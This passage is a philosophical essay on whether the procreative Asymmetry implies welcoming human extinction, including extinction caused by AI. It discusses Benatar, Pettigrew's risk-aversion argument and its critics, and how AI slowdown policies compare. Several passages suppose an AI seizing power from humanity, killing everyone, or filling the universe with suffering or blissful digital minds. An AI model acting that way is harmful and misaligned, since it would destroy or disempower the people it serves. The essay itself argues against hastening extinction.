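5. We should bring about the better outcome, or at least do nothing to prevent it.

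It follows that we should welcome extinction, including extinction caused by AI, and oppose any slowdown that would prevent it.

Philosophers have mostly used this objection against negative utilitarianism. Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own theory in 1955. The Asymmetry is a more modest view. It gives full weight to the happiness of existing people and is compatible with strict rules against killing, so someone who accepts it can reject more of the premises than a negative utilitarian can. Only premise 2 seems beyond serious dispute, since a large population will always include some people with terrible luck.

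### Whether happiness counts for nothing

The philosopher David Benatar accepts something close to premise 1. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who exists has some pleasure, which is good, and some pain, which is bad. If she had never existed, the absence of her pain would be good and the absence of her pleasure wouldn't be bad. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people with very happy lives, and that humanity should stop having children and die out.

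The Asymmetry forbids creating Zeke but allows creating Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering. To reach Benatar's conclusion, you would have to add that happiness can't justify any suffering. Pummer denies this, as does anyone who lets happy lives offset miserable ones. If one life in a million is miserable, Thomas's additive rule permits humanity either to carry on or to die out, as far as future people are concerned.

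In a future where nearly everyone is miserable, there are too few happy lives to offset the miserable ones. A believer in the Asymmetry might well think an empty world better than that one, but so would a total utilitarian.

### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Even someone who accepts offsetting may have reason to favour extinction if she is cautious about risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, starts from the total view, on which happy future lives count fully in favour of survival, and argues that a moderately cautious person should still want extinction to come sooner. He doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the total view or the moral theory behind it, but remains agnostic himself.

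His example has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

If we simply multiply values by probabilities, survival looks very good, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is then worth about a billion happy years.

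Pettigrew instead uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an outcome's weight also depends on how it ranks among the others. You transform the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, for instance by raising it to the power 1.5. The long happy future then gets a weight of (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The long miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. So the misery has nearly five times the weight of the happiness, although it is far less likely. Making survival more likely raises the chance of both futures, and on these weights that does more harm than good.

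This much caution isn't strange. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would be about as happy with a guarantee of seeing 35 new species as with an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

The argument is a problem for a believer in the Asymmetry who thinks happiness can offset misery across the whole gamble. In Pettigrew's example, the expected happiness is a hundred times the expected misery and easily offsets it without risk aversion, but with these risk-averse weights almost four-fifths of the misery is left over. She could reply that we should be risk-neutral when we choose for others, and Thomas's extension of his rule to gambles does use ordinary expected values. But she would then have to defend that neutrality as well as the Asymmetry.

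Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't cautious themselves should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader can't consult them, but she knows that three would rather turn back than risk a serious fall. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious people affected by a decision. Since most people are cautious and future people probably will be too, we should be cautious about their future.

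In the published reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the hikers case more simply, by saying that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect how cautious future people are. Suppose you can either have a cautious child in your twenties, with even chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child in your thirties, who would love risk and be certain of a satisfactory life. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have had the other.

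These are good objections to adopting other people's attitudes to risk, but they don't answer someone who is cautious on her own account. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore add that, even if avoiding a miserable future is our overriding aim, extinction may be a poor way to do it. We could instead work against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever our attitude to risk, a given fall in the chance of a miserable future is better if it raises the chance of a happy or middling future rather than the chance of extinction.

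This last point relies on a broadly utilitarian way of valuing outcomes. Someone who rejects all offsetting can't use it as easily, because a middling future would contain some misery and an empty one wouldn't. But she can accept their other point, that attempts to hasten extinction could make a miserable future more likely. One example they give is faster progress towards dangerous AI, which might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

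### Whether extinction would end the misery

Premise 3 is least plausible when AI is the cause of extinction. A system that killed everyone might then create suffering workers or conscious simulations. Knutsson reports Tomasik's view that AI is the only known technology highly likely to kill every human, and is also unusually likely to replace us with a vastly larger number of sentient beings. Knutsson therefore thinks extinction by AI would probably not be the best option even for a negative utilitarian.

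This can be put as a formula. Let S be the probability that humanity survives advanced AI, q the chance of mass misery if it does, and a the chance of mass misery if AI kills everyone. If the amount of misery would be about the same either way, the total risk is

S × q + (1 − S) × a.

Making survival more likely raises the risk of misery only if q is greater than a. The extinction objection assumes that a is zero. Nobody has good estimates of q or a, but they might well be close, because the same AI technology could create suffering minds whether or not humans were in charge.

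Other animals complicate the question further. If humans disappeared, factory farming would stop, which would prevent a lot of misery. Knutsson quotes ratings of farm animals' lifetime welfare, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields. Norwood gave beef cattle 6 and caged hens −8, while Shields gave them 2 and −7. But wild animals would spread into the space humans left. Many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so their lives may often be bad too. If humans survived, they might one day be able to help these animals, though few people try now.

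Survivors might also prevent suffering beyond Earth. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case with two planets, ours and a neighbour, and a 30% chance that civilisation turns into a dystopia wherever it arises. If humanity dies out now, the chance of a dystopia on the other planet is 30%. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to stop civilisation from arising there, which lowers the risk to 15%. Someone trying to prevent suffering on that planet therefore has a reason to wait, but a risk-averse person using Buchak's theory may prefer humanity to die out at once, because waiting also halves the chance of a utopia there.

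Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, weigh many considerations of this kind. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of their article, summarises them as arguing that our descendants will probably share the values that people today would hold on reflection, and will have the technology to act on them. They argue that survival could be good even for people who care mainly about suffering, because our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists in the universe, or settle regions that a crueller civilisation would otherwise take. They also argue that efforts to prevent extinction tend to improve international cooperation and reduce the risk of other catastrophes.

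On the total view, the prospect of happy descendants is central to this case, but on an asymmetric view it gives no requiring reason to prevent extinction. The points about relieving suffering, displacing crueller civilisations and improving cooperation remain. DiGiovanni doubts that survivors would relieve more suffering than they caused. He thinks artificial minds may get even less sympathy than animals because they are stranger to us. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, in another response to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, also argue that reducing extinction risk could do more harm than good in expectation.

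DiGiovanni favours views that rank whole outcomes and give suffering special weight, and he isn't defending the Asymmetry. One of his principles is that a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers is no worse than any world with huge numbers of wholly miserable beings, however many others the second world contains. A believer in the Asymmetry who accepts offsetting between lives need not agree. But his doubts about what survivors would do matter to her too, because she can't assume that survival would reduce misery. If humanity survived, it could start a programme to help wild animals, but it could also build factory farms on other planets.

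### The deaths of existing people

Benatar distinguishes between two ways for humanity to end. People could stop having children and die of old age, or something could kill them. He accepts only the first, and nearly all other supporters of human extinction agree with him. He allows that it might be right to keep having some children for a while, so that the last generation doesn't suffer too much from being the last.

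Extinction by AI would almost certainly kill people who want to live. The Asymmetry does not reduce the harm to them, and *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that this harm alone could make even a fairly small reduction in the chance of extinction well worth its cost.

But if we reject offsetting and add up harms, the harm of the deaths may not outweigh the harm of future miserable lives. Eight billion people with 40 years left each would lose 320 billion years of life. In Thornley's Good Future, if one life in a million were miserable, there would be seven trillion years of miserable life, about 22 times as much. If good AI would have let existing people live another 1,400 years each, they would lose 11 trillion years, which is more than the years of miserable life. But it would be strange if the case against letting eight billion people die depended on medicine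 soon improving dramatically.

If humanity died out peacefully, nobody would die early, but existing people would still lose something. Many of them want grandchildren, or hope that others will carry on their work. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from such attachments and projects among its last few generations. He thinks any impartial reasons to prolong it will probably turn into reasons to hasten its end. An asymmetric view can count the last generations' wishes as reasons to carry on for a while longer, but not for a billion years.

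### Whether we should bring about the better outcome

Premise 5 assumes that the empty future is better and that we should therefore choose it. Pummer's version of the Asymmetry doesn't rank outcomes. A participant in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of existential choices gave a good argument against combining the Asymmetry with such a ranking. The argument, with one number changed here so that the totals work, compares four populations.

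| Population | Ann | Moe | Lee | Pat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist |
| B | 5 | Doesn't exist | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | Doesn't exist |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | Doesn't exist |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same welfare levels. D is better than C if we add up welfare, since the same people exist and the total is higher. So D is better than B. If B is better than A because it avoids Moe's misery, then D must also be better than A. But D differs from A only in adding Lee, who is happy, and neutrality implies that adding a happy person does not make an outcome better. To keep neutrality, we would have to deny that B is better than A, and that denial is very hard to believe.

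Someone who treats the Asymmetry as a view about acts can avoid this problem. She doesn't have to call the empty future better, so premise 5 doesn't require her to choose it. She still has to ask whether causing extinction would be right, but she can appeal to the ordinary belief that killing is wrong even when it would lead to better results. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Killing eight billion people to prevent misery among others would violate the same rule.

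A rule against killing gives us a stronger objection to causing extinction than to letting it happen. A company that releases an AI likely to kill everyone breaks the rule, or at least imposes a lethal risk that nobody has consented to. A government that fails to stop the company hasn't killed anyone, so we need another reason why it must act, such as its duty to protect its citizens. That duty is familiar and strong, but we can normally weigh it against other aims, so a large enough reduction in misery could in principle outweigh it.

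Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism by arguing that total utilitarians face a problem at least as bad, because their theory would justify killing everybody and replacing them with beings whose total welfare was slightly higher. He thinks this is worse, since killing to prevent something terrible is usually easier to excuse than killing to create more happiness. AI makes the replacement case less fanciful, because a powerful system might be able to fill the universe with blissful digital minds if it killed us first. So a total utilitarian can't treat the extinction objection as a reason to prefer her own theory. But someone who believes in rights rejects both kinds of killing, so the comparison gives her no reason to become a negative utilitarian.

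Some philosophers respond by changing the theory. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) replaces the aim of minimising suffering with a theory based on needs, so that negative utilitarianism no longer requires us to end all sentient life.

There are also practical reasons not to pursue extinction. Knutsson notes that people with unusual aims have strong reasons to compromise with everyone else. DiGiovanni doubts that reducing extinction risk does good, but he firmly opposes attempts to increase it. Such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values and make other catastrophes more likely, and the moral view behind them might be mistaken. Moral uncertainty matters especially here because extinction is permanent. If humanity survives and later concludes that it should die out, it can still do so peacefully. But this option may not last, because people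 suffering under a permanent dictatorship would have no say in how long it continued.

These practical reasons are strong enough to rule out doing anything to hasten extinction, but they don't show that accidental extinction would be bad. Knutsson makes a similar criticism of utilitarians who say that a good person would develop a character that stops her from killing everyone. That may be true, but their theory still implies that killing everyone would be right if it had the best results.

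The table shows which replies are available under each of three versions of the Asymmetry. The view that only total harm matters is close to McDermott's Harm Minimization View.

| Reply | No offsetting; only total harm matters | No offsetting; limits on killing | Offsetting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy lives can make up for miserable ones | No | No | Yes, unless misery is too common |
| Extinction would kill eight billion people | Yes, but enough misery could outweigh this | Yes | Yes |
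| Killing them is wrong whatever the totals | No | Yes | Yes, if the view includes limits on killing |
| AI may create misery after killing us, or survivors may relieve it | Yes, if the facts support it | Yes, if the facts support it | Yes, if the facts support it |
| Uncertainty and cooperation count against drastic acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The extinction objection is therefore most serious for someone who rejects offsetting and thinks only the total harm matters. She can answer it only with practical arguments and uncertain claims about what would happen after extinction.

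### Improving the future instead of securing it

A believer in the Asymmetry who rejects the case for extinction need not prioritise survival. In the 2025 forum discussion, one participant with an asymmetric person-affecting view argued that such a believer should mainly work on how well things go if humanity survives. Preventing extinction saves the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if humanity survives anyway, its descendants could be far more numerous, and their misery would count.

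Another participant compared this to raising children. We don't blame poor parents for raising a child with few advantages if the child's life is likely to be worth living. But a millionaire who chose to raise a child in hardship, and kept the money, would be acting badly, even though neither the millionaire nor the poor parents had a duty to have a child. Similarly, a civilisation may have no duty to create future people, but if it does create them, it may still have a duty not to treat them carelessly.

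How much the duty covers depends on the version of the Asymmetry. A narrow view mainly requires preventing miserable lives, while a wide view also favours excellent lives over merely good ones, so it gives much more reason to improve the future.

Pettigrew's model gives some support to this approach. In his main example, preventing extinction doesn't change how likely a surviving humanity is to be happy. When he lets both of his imaginary charities spend some of their money on improving the future, a relatively small improvement makes the charity that prevents extinction the better choice for someone with the moderate caution described above. For more cautious people, the improvement has to be much larger.

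The two aims can also overlap. A third participant replied that a global moratorium on superintelligence would protect humanity's survival, reduce the risk of suffering caused by AI and leave time to prevent factory farming in space. The person who wanted to focus on improving the future agreed that this seemed true, but doubted that a moratorium was the best use of extra effort, partly because more groups might enter the race during a pause. The reply was that a proper moratorium would include a worldwide taboo on the research. That would solve the problem if countries kept to it, but it is much more demanding than most pauses governments might adopt.

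### Two kinds of slowdown

The formula for misery risk shows why the effects of a slowdown matter. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving advanced AI, and a 5% chance of mass misery if it survives. The table compares three slowdowns, using two guesses about the chance of mass misery if AI kills everyone. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Misery risk if a is 2% | Misery risk if a is 10% |
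|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Extinction risk falls from 20% to 10% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Chance of misery after survival falls from 5% to 4% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Both | 3.8% | 4.6% |

If an AI that kills everyone is fairly unlikely to create misery afterwards, a slowdown that only prevents extinction raises misery risk by 0.3 percentage points and prevents 800 million deaths in expectation. Someone who allows offsetting across the whole gamble needn't count the extra misery against the slowdown, because survival also makes happy lives more likely. Preventing the deaths might make the slowdown a duty, though the happy lives don't.

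Someone who rejects offsetting has a harder choice. If she thinks a miserable life is as bad as an early death and cares only about the totals, she should oppose this slowdown when the miserable future would contain more than about 270 billion miserable lives. If she thinks the government has a special duty to prevent the killing of its citizens, she may support it anyway. If an AI that killed everyone would be more likely than humanity to create misery, as in the right-hand column, she faces no conflict, because preventing extinction also makes misery less likely.

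The case is much clearer for a slowdown that makes misery less likely among survivors. It lowers the risk of misery in both columns without reducing the chance that happy people will exist. On Thomas's rule, the fast path then has no extra happiness to offset its extra misery. So people who accept offsetting and people who reject it both have a reason to support this slowdown, and the remaining question is whether existing people would lose too much from it.
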